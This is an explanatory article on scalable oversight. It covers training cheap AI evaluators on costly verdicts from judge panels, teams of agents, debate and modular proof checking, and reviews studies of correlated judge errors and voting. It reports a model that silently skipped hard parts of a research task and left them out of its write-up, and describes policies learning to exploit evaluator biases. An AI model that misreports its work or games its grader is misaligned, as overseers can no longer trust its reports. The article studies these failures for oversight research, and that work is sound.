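# Costly AI evaluations as training data for cheap evaluators

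## The proposal and the terms it needs

Training a cheap evaluator on costly AI evaluations is a proposed way to grade work that nobody can judge well in a few minutes, such as long proofs, research reports or philosophical arguments. A developer first has AI systems spend a very large amount of labour judging a small number of these items. The developer then trains a much cheaper model to predict those verdicts and uses it for grading from then on. The idea belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to use AI systems to evaluate other AI systems' work.

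Developers need cheap evaluators because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A training run repeats this loop a great many times, so each grade has to be cheap. In a 2025 essay on automating AI safety research, Joe Carlsmith gives the training signal as a core reason evaluation matters for automating any kind of work. Developers who do not train on their evaluations can still use them to see which changes to a system helped.

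For some tasks, grades can be both cheap and reliable. A program can run code against a set of tests or compare a number with the known answer. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) points out that in chess the trainer only has to look at who won and need not understand the strategy. A hard-to-check task is one whose results neither a program nor a quick reading can grade reliably. A research report, for example, can have tidy charts and a confident summary while the underlying analysis is wrong, and a grader that skims it will respond mostly to the charts and summary. Training on such grades pushes the policy towards reports that look sound.

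Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks this already happens. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project, which included reproducing a published paper. The model often skipped substantial parts of the work without saying so in its write-up. In his experience, these tended to be the trickier parts, where a program could not easily check the result. He mostly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes accepted the write-up even when he had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. This is one researcher's experience with two models on unusually difficult tasks, and the cause is his inference. He also gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink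 greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs cannot verify the work.

### The four steps

The proposal is to pay for good grades on a few items and to have a model carry them over to the rest.

1. Choose items. The developer picks a limited set of examples of the kind of work that it wants to grade.
2. Evaluate them at great cost. On each item, AI systems produce a verdict with far more labour than the developer could spend on every item. This is a costly evaluation.
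3. Train a cheap evaluator. The developer stores each verdict with its item as a training example, a costly label, and trains a model to predict the verdict from the item in one short pass.
4. Use the cheap evaluator at scale. It grades the items that no costly evaluation ever covered, whether to pick out the best ones, to measure progress or to train another model.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory wants a model that writes good 20-page research reports. It collects a set of reports and has a team of 50 AI agents spend a day evaluating each one. An agent is a language model that can take many steps in a row and use tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine. Some agents rerun the report's analysis, some read the papers it cites, and others look for holes in the argument. On one report, they find that the main result disappears once they correct a data-processing mistake, and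 the team gives it a score of 3 out of 10. The cheap evaluator trains on the reports and their scores, without seeing the agents' work, until it can read a new report once and predict the team's score. A single reading takes little enough compute that the laboratory can evaluate every report its policy writes.

A more familiar way to get good labels is to pay human experts for them, and the training step would be the same. But Carlsmith notes that AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is a young field with few experts who can give feedback and few examples of good work. A laboratory can add AI labour by buying more computing time, but it cannot add experts that way. On the other hand, people have some idea of what an experienced researcher's opinion is worth, while the laboratory would have to establish what a verdict from 50 agents is worth.

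The laboratory could also skip the cheap evaluator and send every report to the team of 50. This would avoid any errors the evaluator makes in imitating the team's judgments. It may well be the better choice for a handful of important decisions, such as a last check before releasing a model. It does not work during a training run, because the policy keeps producing new reports and each one needs a grade before training can continue.

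### Judges, reward models and distillation

LLM judges, which are language models prompted or trained to grade another model's output, now do most quick grading of open-ended work. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) defines the term broadly. A judge may assess one item, a pair or a list, with or without a reference answer, and return a score, a ranking, a label or a written assessment. It can also explain its reasoning and suggest improvements. By that definition, the team of 50 agents and the cheap evaluator are both LLM judges, and they differ in how much work goes into each verdict. When the verdict is only whether a solution or proof is correct, researchers usually call the judge a verifier.

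A reward model is an evaluator whose scores are used to train a policy. If the laboratory uses its cheap evaluator only to rank finished reports for a reader, the evaluator is just a judge. It becomes a reward model once the laboratory trains the report-writing model on its scores.

Distillation means training a cheaper model to reproduce the outputs of a more expensive model or process. Usually a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one. Here the small model is trained to reproduce only the final product of a whole investigation. The opposite move, amplification, gets better answers from a model by using many copies, more time or tools, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The day of work by 50 agents is amplification, and training the cheap evaluator on their verdicts is distillation.

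This scheme therefore trains two models, the cheap evaluator by imitation and the policy by reward. If the evaluator reads a report and predicts 7 when the team's verdict was 3, the training procedure reduces the gap. The report and its label were fixed beforehand, so the evaluator cannot change what it has to judge. The policy writes a report, the evaluator scores it 7, and the training procedure makes similar reports more likely. Nobody shows the policy a correct answer, and the policy itself writes the text that the evaluator reads.

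Suppose the cheap evaluator overrates reports with long limitations sections because good reports in the training set happened to have them. If the laboratory uses it only to sort existing reports, some of them will get scores that are too high. If the laboratory trains a policy on those scores, the policy will tend to write long limitations sections in every report, including the bad ones. An evaluator can therefore predict the team's verdicts on existing reports well and still be a poor training signal.

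### Whether judging is easier than producing

The second step assumes that AI systems can judge work well even when they might not have been able to produce it themselves. Leike defends this assumption in his talk by arguing that evaluation is easier than generation in a great many domains. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Spectators can see who is playing well in a sport they could never play at that level, and a buyer can choose between smartphones without knowing how to build one. His main example is software. A person who reads a large code base will miss many of its bugs, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input on which it fails, the person can confirm the bug fairly easily.

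Leike also named exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is one's signature. Later in the talk he doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good. But he claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research. He argued that if good ideas were as hard to evaluate as to generate, a researcher who had one could not convey it to anyone, and everyone would have to wait until they had the same idea themselves.

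This is a fair argument that judging research takes less work than doing it, but it doesn't show how much less. A field can pass on good ideas even if its members need months to judge one. Carlsmith adds that people judging a colleague's paper often have good evidence, beyond the paper itself, that the colleague was honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence is harder to get when the writer is an AI system. He also points out that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

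In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt considers AI systems completing a project that involves messy conceptual reasoning, needs a lot of context and amounts to several years of human work. He expects that the relevant people would need years, or at least many months, to check it. Better oversight methods might speed them up, but he is unsure that the gain would be large in every domain that matters.

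The software example also shows that confirming a bug is easy once somebody has pointed to it, and that the work lies in finding it. A costly evaluation includes that search. The cheap evaluator reads the text once, with nothing pointed out, and has to guess whether a search would have found a problem. Leike's principle therefore gives some support to the second step of the proposal but very little to the third.

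### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described alternating amplification and distillation in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model (amplification), the model learns to imitate the answers (distillation), and the improved copies help with the next round. They wanted a model that could answer hard questions in general, whereas the proposal here uses the same method only to judge how good a given item is.

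Carlsmith's essay extends distillation from answers to evaluations. He lists it among the techniques of scalable oversight and describes it as training AIs to imitate the output of a "potentially expensive" evaluation process, then using those AIs as part of a new one. The original process may itself combine other techniques, such as splitting an evaluation into smaller tasks. The essay includes no experiment on this, and he calls it an open question how far such techniques go. He worries that a giant team of average crowd workers would be ill-equipped to evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if they could split the job into small parts and listen to AIs debate it. The same could be true of 50 agents if none of them can follow the decisive step in a report. Carlsmith takes some comfort in only needing to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which seems to him substantially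 easier than evaluating work far beyond that level.

Greenblatt discusses very hard-to-check conceptual work more fully in the Redwood Research post. The post is about deference, by which he means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. People who plan to defer need to know beforehand whether the AIs do good work where nobody can easily check it. Several of Greenblatt's suggestions are parts of the four-step plan, though he does not present the four steps together.

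One concerns testing. He thinks an expensive but reasonably accurate test may be easier to build than a cheap one, and he suggests that developers work mostly against cheaper, worse evaluations and run the expensive ones from time to time. Cheap stand-ins might be most useful after expensive tests have found a specific problem, which a stand-in can then be designed to detect. Such a stand-in may show whether a change has improved a model without showing how good the model now is. He also warns that optimising for a stand-in is likely to make behaviour worse in the end, especially when the aim is alignment.

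His suggestions for training come closer still. Developers could find better ways of combining strong and weak labels when they train reward models, or help models learn more from each example, so that they need expensive oversight less often. They could also build a slower, better-aligned AI and distil it into a faster one. The faster model would then behave well on average, to the extent that it can fit the slower one, though rare failures might remain. The post also mentions having many AIs check a piece of work, mainly as an expense that developers may have to bear when they do not trust any single system to do a good job.

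Judging by current language models, Greenblatt does not think that a policy trained purely to imitate good work, without a grader, would come close to being competitive. Good evaluations are therefore still needed, but they are difficult to get in the hardest domains. In philosophy and other conceptual work, he writes, people cannot get a highly accurate answer by spending much more effort, and a model trained on their judgments might end up approximating those judgments, errors included. He is writing about human judges, but if the same is true of AI systems, having 50 agents spend a day evaluating a philosophical report would cost more without making the verdict much better.

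## Many verdicts on one item: sampling, panels and voting

The simplest way to spend more on evaluating an item is to ask for many short verdicts and combine them. To grade a research report, for example, a laboratory could have one LLM judge score it 25 times, or 25 different judges score it once each. Nobody has to design an investigation, and all the calls can run at the same time. Most of the gain tends to come from the first few verdicts, because later ones mostly contain the same mistakes.

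### Asking one judge again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a judge may give the same report a 6 on one call and an 8 on the next. Averaging reduces this scatter. If a judge's scores for one item have variance σ², the average of k independent calls has variance σ²/k. Averaging does not reduce the gap between the judge's mean score and the score the item deserves, so if a judge tends to give a bad report a 7, the average of a thousand calls will still be about 7.

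In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026), who work for the vendor Composo AI, measured how much averaging repeated scores improves a judge's accuracy. They used RewardBench 2, in which each question comes with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge scores every answer from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if it scores the good one higher than all the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of the questions with one score per answer and on 81.5% with the average of eight, at five times the cost. Three scores were enough for about 70% of the gain.

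Part of the improvement comes from breaking ties. With single whole-number scores, 20.4% of the questions ended in a tie, which counted as a failure, and averaging eight scores cut that to 4.5%. Weaker models gained more. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model tested, rose by 19.1 points to 71.4%, roughly what the full model achieved with one score. Adding a sentence to the prompt about what matters for that kind of question raised the full model's single-score result by 3 points at almost no extra cost. Lail and Markham interpret averaging as noise control rather than new judgement. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the items were only a few hundred words long, so the gain could be different for a reasoning model grading a 20-page report.

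### The arithmetic of voting

Using several different judges might also correct the mistakes that one judge makes every time. When the verdict is simply right or wrong, the usual way to combine them is a majority vote. Suppose an odd number n of judges each give the right verdict with probability p, and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake on an item makes another's no more likely. The majority is then right with probability

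P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. For five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 0.309, that four are is 0.360 and that all five are is 0.168. The total is about 84%. With 25 such judges it is about 98%.

According to the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785, if voters are independent and better than chance, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows and approaches certainty. If judges are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. For example, if each judge is right only 40% of the time on some type of report, the majority in a panel of five is right about 32% of the time, and in a panel of 25 about 15%. A panel can therefore improve a laboratory's labels on ordinary reports while making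 them worse on reports with a subtle flaw that most judges miss.

### What shared errors cost

Independence is a strong assumption for language models, because many of them learned from similar text. The usual measure of dependence is the correlation r between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items.

Let each judge's error be 1 on an item that it gets wrong and 0 otherwise, with variance v. The average error of n independent judges has variance v/n. If every pair of judges has correlation r, the variance is (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent judges gives the effective size of the panel:

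effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty-five judges with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 25/8.2, or about three, independent judges, and five are equivalent to 2.3. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no panel is equivalent to more than about 3.3 independent judges.

The effective size describes how much independent information the votes contain, but the accuracy of the majority also depends on how the judges come to share errors. Suppose that 11 reports in every 100 contain a flaw that no judge on the panel can detect, and that on the other 89 each judge is right 79% of the time, independently. Each judge is then right about 70% of the time overall, as before, and the correlation is about 0.3. A majority vote of five judges is right 83% of the time, almost as often as with five independent judges. But 25 judges reach only 89%, compared with 98% under independence,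 and adding more judges cannot raise that figure because they would all get the 11 flawed reports wrong.

Judges can make the same error because they share a weakness or because they all lack the same evidence. If a report's main result depends on a data-processing mistake that shows up only in the code, every judge that reads just the report is likely to miss it. To catch such mistakes, a laboratory would need agents that can open the code, which the next section covers.

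### How often models make the same mistakes

Two studies from 2025 found that models share many of their errors and that better models share more of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong options would have given 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when neither was true of them. (These are rates of agreement on wrong answers, so they cannot stand in for r in the formula.)

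Kim and colleagues also had some of the models judge the others without access to the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that removes this effect. It takes the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, and divides by the largest value that difference could take. Across 130 models, more accurate models were more similar by this measure, even when they came from different developers. Model judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after controlling for those models' accuracy. The researchers warn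 that the trend toward similarity could undermine juries of language models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r directly for a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors, r, was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges and five of them equivalent to almost 2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time.

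The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge nearly matched the panel at 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a laboratory needs an answer key to know which judge is best. Without one, it would still have done better with the panel than with a judge picked at random, since the average judge in the main experiment was right about 68% of the time. The human annotators also disagreed on some of the items, and an "error" the judges shared on those items may be a defensible reading.

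*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included much newer models. Its judges picked the better of two answers, again with a known key. The table gives each panel's results on the same 400 pairs, alongside Kohli's main result.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72.0% |
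| Hossain and colleagues: small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All six plus the five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies and still had the highest correlation. Adding weak judges to strong ones doubled the effective size of the panel, since the two groups made different mistakes. Yet the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strong judges alone, so choosing a panel by effective size would have meant choosing the worse one. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was more accurate. It reached 71.3%, while the three strong judges reached 68.0% by voting, below their individual average of 71%.

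Some of the correlation among strong judges may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is marked as making the same error. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few such items could be a large share of all recorded errors. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but those judges made many more real errors.

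Changing the prompt adds less variety than changing the model, at least in some settings. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still beat each of its members. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. When the models debated one another, every debate scored below its strongest member working alone.

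Correlated votes can also mislead developers who use a panel to compare two systems. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations made the difference between the systems statistically significant, but treating them as 100 observations did not. The two tests disagreed in this way in up to 28% of the study's comparisons.

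### Weighting judges without an answer key

A simple majority vote gives careless and careful judges equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each judge's reliability when nobody knows the right answers. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct. It then measures how often each judge agrees with those provisional answers, revises the answers by giving more weight to the more reliable judges, and repeats these two steps until the results settle. The full method estimates a judge's reliability separately for each possible right answer, because a judge may be good at recognising sound reports but bad at noticing flawed ones.

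Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time and judges B and C are each right 60% of the time. On one report, A finds a fatal flaw and the other two call the report sound. If sound and flawed reports are equally common, the odds that the report is flawed are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1.

A majority vote would have labelled it sound. These reliabilities can be estimated without an answer key from how often the judges agree. If the three judges err independently, A agrees with B on 58% of reports and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. If every judge is also better than chance and equally accurate on sound and flawed reports, the only accuracies that fit those rates are 90% for A and 60% for B and C. Telling 58% from 52% takes many hundreds of reports, though, and a laboratory that spends heavily on each item may not have that many.

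The method fails badly if the judges share their errors. If C were replaced with an exact copy of B, the two would agree on every report, and each would still agree with A on 58%. Under the assumption that errors are independent, this pattern fits two perfect judges and one that is right 58% of the time. The method would therefore give almost all the weight to B and its copy rather than to A, the only good judge on the panel.

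Kohli found that reweighting did little for his panels, even though real judges are not copies of one another. Dawid and Skene's method and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one, even with access to the right answers. Changing the weights can do little when most judges make the same mistake on an item. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. They also used such examples to choose between voting methods, and chose a plain majority on each of eight datasets about factual accuracy.

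Shared mistakes matter more when the verdicts are used to train a cheap evaluator. Random errors, which are unrelated to an item's features, tend to average out over many training examples. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of item, so a model can learn to reproduce them. Kohli's panel made one such error. Where all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction that was not there. Training on those verdicts would push an evaluator toward the same mistake.

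### Checking and comparing candidates

A laboratory can also put extra work into producing several answers to the same question and picking the best. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested this at large scale with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked each solution up to 50 times. For every check, it rewrote the solution as a formal argument with a theorem and supporting lemmas, looked for errors and judged the solution right or wrong. The solution most often judged right won. If the top three had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

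The table shows the number of problems solved this way and by simply taking the most common answer.

| Test (number of problems) | One attempt | Most common of 200 | Most common of 1,000 | Best after checking 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest (15) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

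Voting on the answers had stopped helping by 200 attempts. On the AIME problems, taking the most common of 10,000 answers did no better than taking the most common of 50, because more samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Checking can pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions reached the same wrong answer and only one reached the right answer. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, while none of those 124 passed more than 36%. However, these results come from single runs, and the AIME score is based on only 15 problems.

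Side-by-side comparison provided much of the benefit on two of the tests. On MATH, checking without it solved 457 problems, slightly fewer than taking the most common answer, and adding it raised the number to 467. On LiveBench Math, it raised the number from 125 to 135. The researchers say comparison helps because models often overlook an error unless directed to its location, which the point where two solutions diverge indicates. This fits Leike's observation that a bug is fairly easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

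Two reports on the same question could help a judge in the same way. If they give different values for the same quantity, at least one must be wrong, and the judge can trace both back to the step where they first differ. But if both reports make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. A comparison also shows only which report is better, so a laboratory that needs an absolute score has to get it another way.

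Zhao and colleagues found that models were much worse at checking without these instructions. They collected difficult cases from their experiments, each with a right and a wrong solution, and asked other models to judge one solution at a time. GPT-4o recognised only 31% of the wrong solutions as wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, 68.8%. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised o1-preview's figure to 79.4% but lowered Claude's to 17.5%, as expected from the voting arithmetic when one judge is usually right and the other usually wrong. On these cases, longer reasoning within each verdict helped far more than extra verdicts from a model that usually missed the error. All three models are now old, and the researchers chose cases that were hard for their own method, so the percentages are weak evidence of how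 often current judges fail.

More structure did not always help. Accuracy fell when the researchers split a solution into pieces and had the model check each piece in a separate conversation. On MATH problems, the model rejected 19% of correct solutions, up from 14%, and accepted 23% of wrong ones, up from 17%. Evaluating a long report by giving each agent one section may cause the same problem, although those agents could also talk to one another.

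The full procedure would have cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks cut this to about $200, and using a smaller model for the checks cut it to $12. Even $12 is too much to spend on every item in a training run, but it may be acceptable for a few thousand labels.

### Writing a reference answer from many attempts

Selecting the best of several attempts discards whatever the others got right. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) had a model read eight attempts at a question and write a new answer that reconciled them, which they call synthesis. They then graded the attempts against this reference answer. For mathematics problems, an attempt earned a reward if its final answer matched the reference answer's. For open-ended health questions, the model turned the reference answer into a rubric of at least five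 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o checked each attempt against the rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria the attempt met.

The researchers tried this with three small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. With synthesis, Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B answered 86% of 500 mathematics problems correctly, compared with 79% for a single attempt and 81% for a majority vote of eight. Its synthesized answer differed from the majority's on about 5% of the problems and was right in 86% of those cases. On about 1% of the problems, it was right even though all eight attempts were wrong. In one such case, the attempts contained different arithmetic mistakes, and the model kept the correct steps from each. When the model was shown only one earlier attempt, it scored 80%, so the improvement did not come from having another try. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest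 of the three at mathematics, did no better with synthesis than with a majority vote.

Voting is impossible on the health questions because every reply is worded differently. On these questions, synthesis beat every method of selecting an existing reply for all three models, though scores were still low. Qwen scored 0.39 with a single reply, 0.40 with the reply it picked as best, and 0.44 with synthesis.

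Jayalath and colleagues then trained the models on the rewards. Llama's score on the health questions rose from 0.29 to 0.38 with rubrics, close to the 0.40 it reached with rubrics written by physicians. When GPT-4o instead judged directly whether each reply was equivalent to the reference answer, the score fell to 0.18. The same reference answer can therefore help or harm training, depending on how it is converted into a grade. GPT-4o also applied the physicians' rubrics in the final test, so some of the measured improvement could come from the models learning what GPT-4o tends to accept.

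Compute as Teacher leaves out the cheap evaluator in the four-step proposal. The developer has to produce a new reference answer for every training question and uses it to train the policy directly. This is practical because this kind of training already generates several attempts per question, and synthesizing the reference answer takes roughly as much compute as one more attempt. It would be impractical if each attempt took a team of agents a day.

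Training also reduced the disagreement that synthesis depends on. As the models improved, their eight attempts became more alike, until the reference answer was hardly better than the attempts and learning stopped. A laboratory that merges 50 reviews of a research report has the same problem from the start if the reviewers think alike. The merged review can list flaws that different reviewers noticed, but it is unlikely to include one that no reviewer hinted at.

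## Long investigations by teams of agents

A team of agents can run the code behind a report and compare the output with the text, which a panel of judges that only reads the report cannot do. A team that works for hours or days can therefore base its verdict on evidence that nobody had at the start.

An investigation is also harder to organise than a vote, because what one agent should look at next often depends on what another has found. The agents therefore have to pass on their findings, and they can pass on mistakes too.

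### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the laboratory's policy has written a report on a new way of training a small model. The main result is that the method cuts the model's error rate on test questions from 20% to 15%. The laboratory gives its 50 agents the report, the code, the data and instructions for scoring. It could divide the work like this:

| Agents | What they receive | What they hand on |
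|---|---|---|
| 1 lead agent | Everything | A list of 40 claims, with the claims that each one rests on |
| 20 that rerun the analysis | A few claims each, the code and the data | Recomputed numbers and the commands behind them |
| 10 that search the literature | Claims about earlier work | Passages that support or contradict each claim |
| 10 that look for counterexamples | The main claims, the code and the data | Cases in which a claim fails, with steps to reproduce them |
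| 8 that argue, four on each side | All the findings so far | The case for a high score, the case for a low one, and replies to both |
| 1 writer | The claims, findings and arguments | A score with written reasons |

The agents that rerun the analysis get an error rate of 15%, as reported, but this shows only that the code produces the reported number. One of the agents looking for counterexamples then writes 1,000 new test questions of the same kind, and the model gets 20% of them wrong, no better than before. Another agent follows up by reading the data preparation code line by line. The script removes duplicate questions only after dividing the data into training and test sets, so copies of many test questions remain in the training set. When the agent reverses the two steps and trains the model again, the error rate stays at 20%.

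The agents defending the report reply that the method may still help with other kinds of data. Their opponents answer that the report contains no results showing this. The writer gives the report 3 out of 10 and attaches the corrected run to its explanation of the score.

Every handover in this process can fail. If the lead agent leaves a claim off the list, nobody checks it. Context can also get lost. The agent with the new questions might report that the model did worse on them but not that they were no harder than the old ones, and the writer might then dismiss the finding.

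A single mistake can also spread through the whole team. If an agent skims the data preparation early on and records in the shared notes that it is sound, the others would have no reason to check it. 49 agents could then adopt a mistake that most of them would not have made alone.

Other faults are inconsistencies between the parts. For example, one section of the report may count errors per question and another per word. An agent can confirm every number in its own section and still miss that the report's comparison of the two is meaningless.

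A team can gather more new evidence in some fields than in others. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging empirical research because they can run experiments and, in some fields, use formal methods such as mathematical proof. In philosophy and in forecasting the long-term future, people mostly have to rely on thinking and arguing, and their disagreements tend to persist. A team evaluating a philosophical report could search the literature and look for counterexamples, but it would have no analysis to rerun.

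### Splitting an item into parts

Mathematical proofs are good for testing splitting, because each part of a proof should follow from stated assumptions and earlier results. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but translating research mathematics into such a language can take experts months or years. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) kept the structure of a formal proof but wrote its content in ordinary language.

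They divide a proof into modules. Each module is a triple (P, c, π), where P is the set of premises, c is the conclusion and π is the argument from P to c. A graph records which modules use the conclusions of which others. It cannot contain a loop, since a loop would be a circular argument. The format also records which modules inherit assumptions from others, so that a line such as "let S be a vector space" applies to everything under it. Checking then takes four steps.

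1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules. It can also compare the result with the original and repair any differences.
2. The model checks each module in a separate call. It sees the module's premises, conclusion and argument, along with the statements of any modules that it relies on, and assumes that those are correct.
3. A further call collects the objections and decides which ones count, because some concern only typos or harmless ambiguities.
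4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

The assumption in step 2 is safe as long as the model checks every module. Some modules rely on no others, so checking them doesn't require the assumption. If they are correct, the modules that build on them start from true statements, and so on up to the theorem. Each call also stays short no matter how long the proof is, which helps because language models tend to do worse as their input grows.

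One solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad proved that a set S could not contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma incorrectly used this as if all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The model found the error when it had the exact earlier statement next to the argument that misused it.

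Barkallah and colleagues compared their modular method with having a model read the whole proof in its original form. Their hardest test used 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. With one run of the modular method, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched one of them. When it read the original proofs, it found 54%, or about three fewer errors, and 76% of its objections matched. More runs raised the share of errors found with the modular method to 71%, but added almost nothing when the model read the original proofs.

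The modular method also did better overall on two larger tests with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. One test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight runs, both methods had missed roughly 40% of the known errors, though the modular one missed somewhat fewer. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, but some of these may have been real, unrecorded errors. The other test used 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. Both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, and the modular one raised 28% fewer false objections.

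Unlike a piece of an ordinary solution, which usually relies on things said elsewhere, a module contains everything needed to check it. This may explain these gains, even though Zhao and colleagues found that a model became less accurate when it checked pieces of a solution in separate conversations. Barkallah and colleagues also checked the original steps one at a time, with and without the full solution for context, and both versions did worse than the full method. Rewriting the proof helped even when the model read the whole rewritten version in one call.

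Rejecting an item whenever any part fails makes false alarms more harmful, because a single one is enough to reject a sound item. Suppose a sound report has 40 claims, and the agents wrongly fault 2% of sound claims. If those mistakes are independent, the report gets through without an objection only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). This makes the third step, deciding which objections count, very important.

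A proof could also establish a different theorem from the one assigned, even if all its modules are valid. For the hardest test, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a separate check that the proof addressed the assigned problem. They tested the method only on mathematics, but they expect it to carry over to other fields where people argue from premises to conclusions. In an empirical report, many of the premises would be facts about data and code, which an agent would have to look up or test.

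Dividing work poorly can take more time than it saves. In 2018, the research organisation Ought, which studied how to split up thinking tasks, helped run an experiment in which programmers worked on mathematical coding problems in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes and then left the code and notes to somebody new. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and spent a total of 48 hours on them but solved only four, although one person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The organisers concluded that the relay was probably less efficient than one person's work, but they had run no rigorous comparison, and many problems had only a few participants. One chain of 41 people failed to solve its problem, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found in ten minutes.

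Programmers did better in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans* (2024), where a model learned to choose ways of splitting a faulty program that would help people repair it. With this help, 30 programmers solved 33.3% more problems, and both experts and non-experts worked at least twice as fast. One of many differences between the two experiments is that the relay players had to work out how to divide each problem during their ten minutes.

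### Arguing before a judge

Debate, which Irving and colleagues described in 2018, divides the work differently. Two agents defend opposite verdicts on the same item and reply to each other, and then a judge decides. The method is appealing because an agent arguing against a report has a strong incentive to find the report's worst flaw and show it to the judge, who then only has to confirm it.

This works only if the judge can follow the dispute, and Carlsmith's crowd workers probably could not. The side with the weaker case may also argue more persuasively. If both agents run on the same model, both may miss the same flaws.

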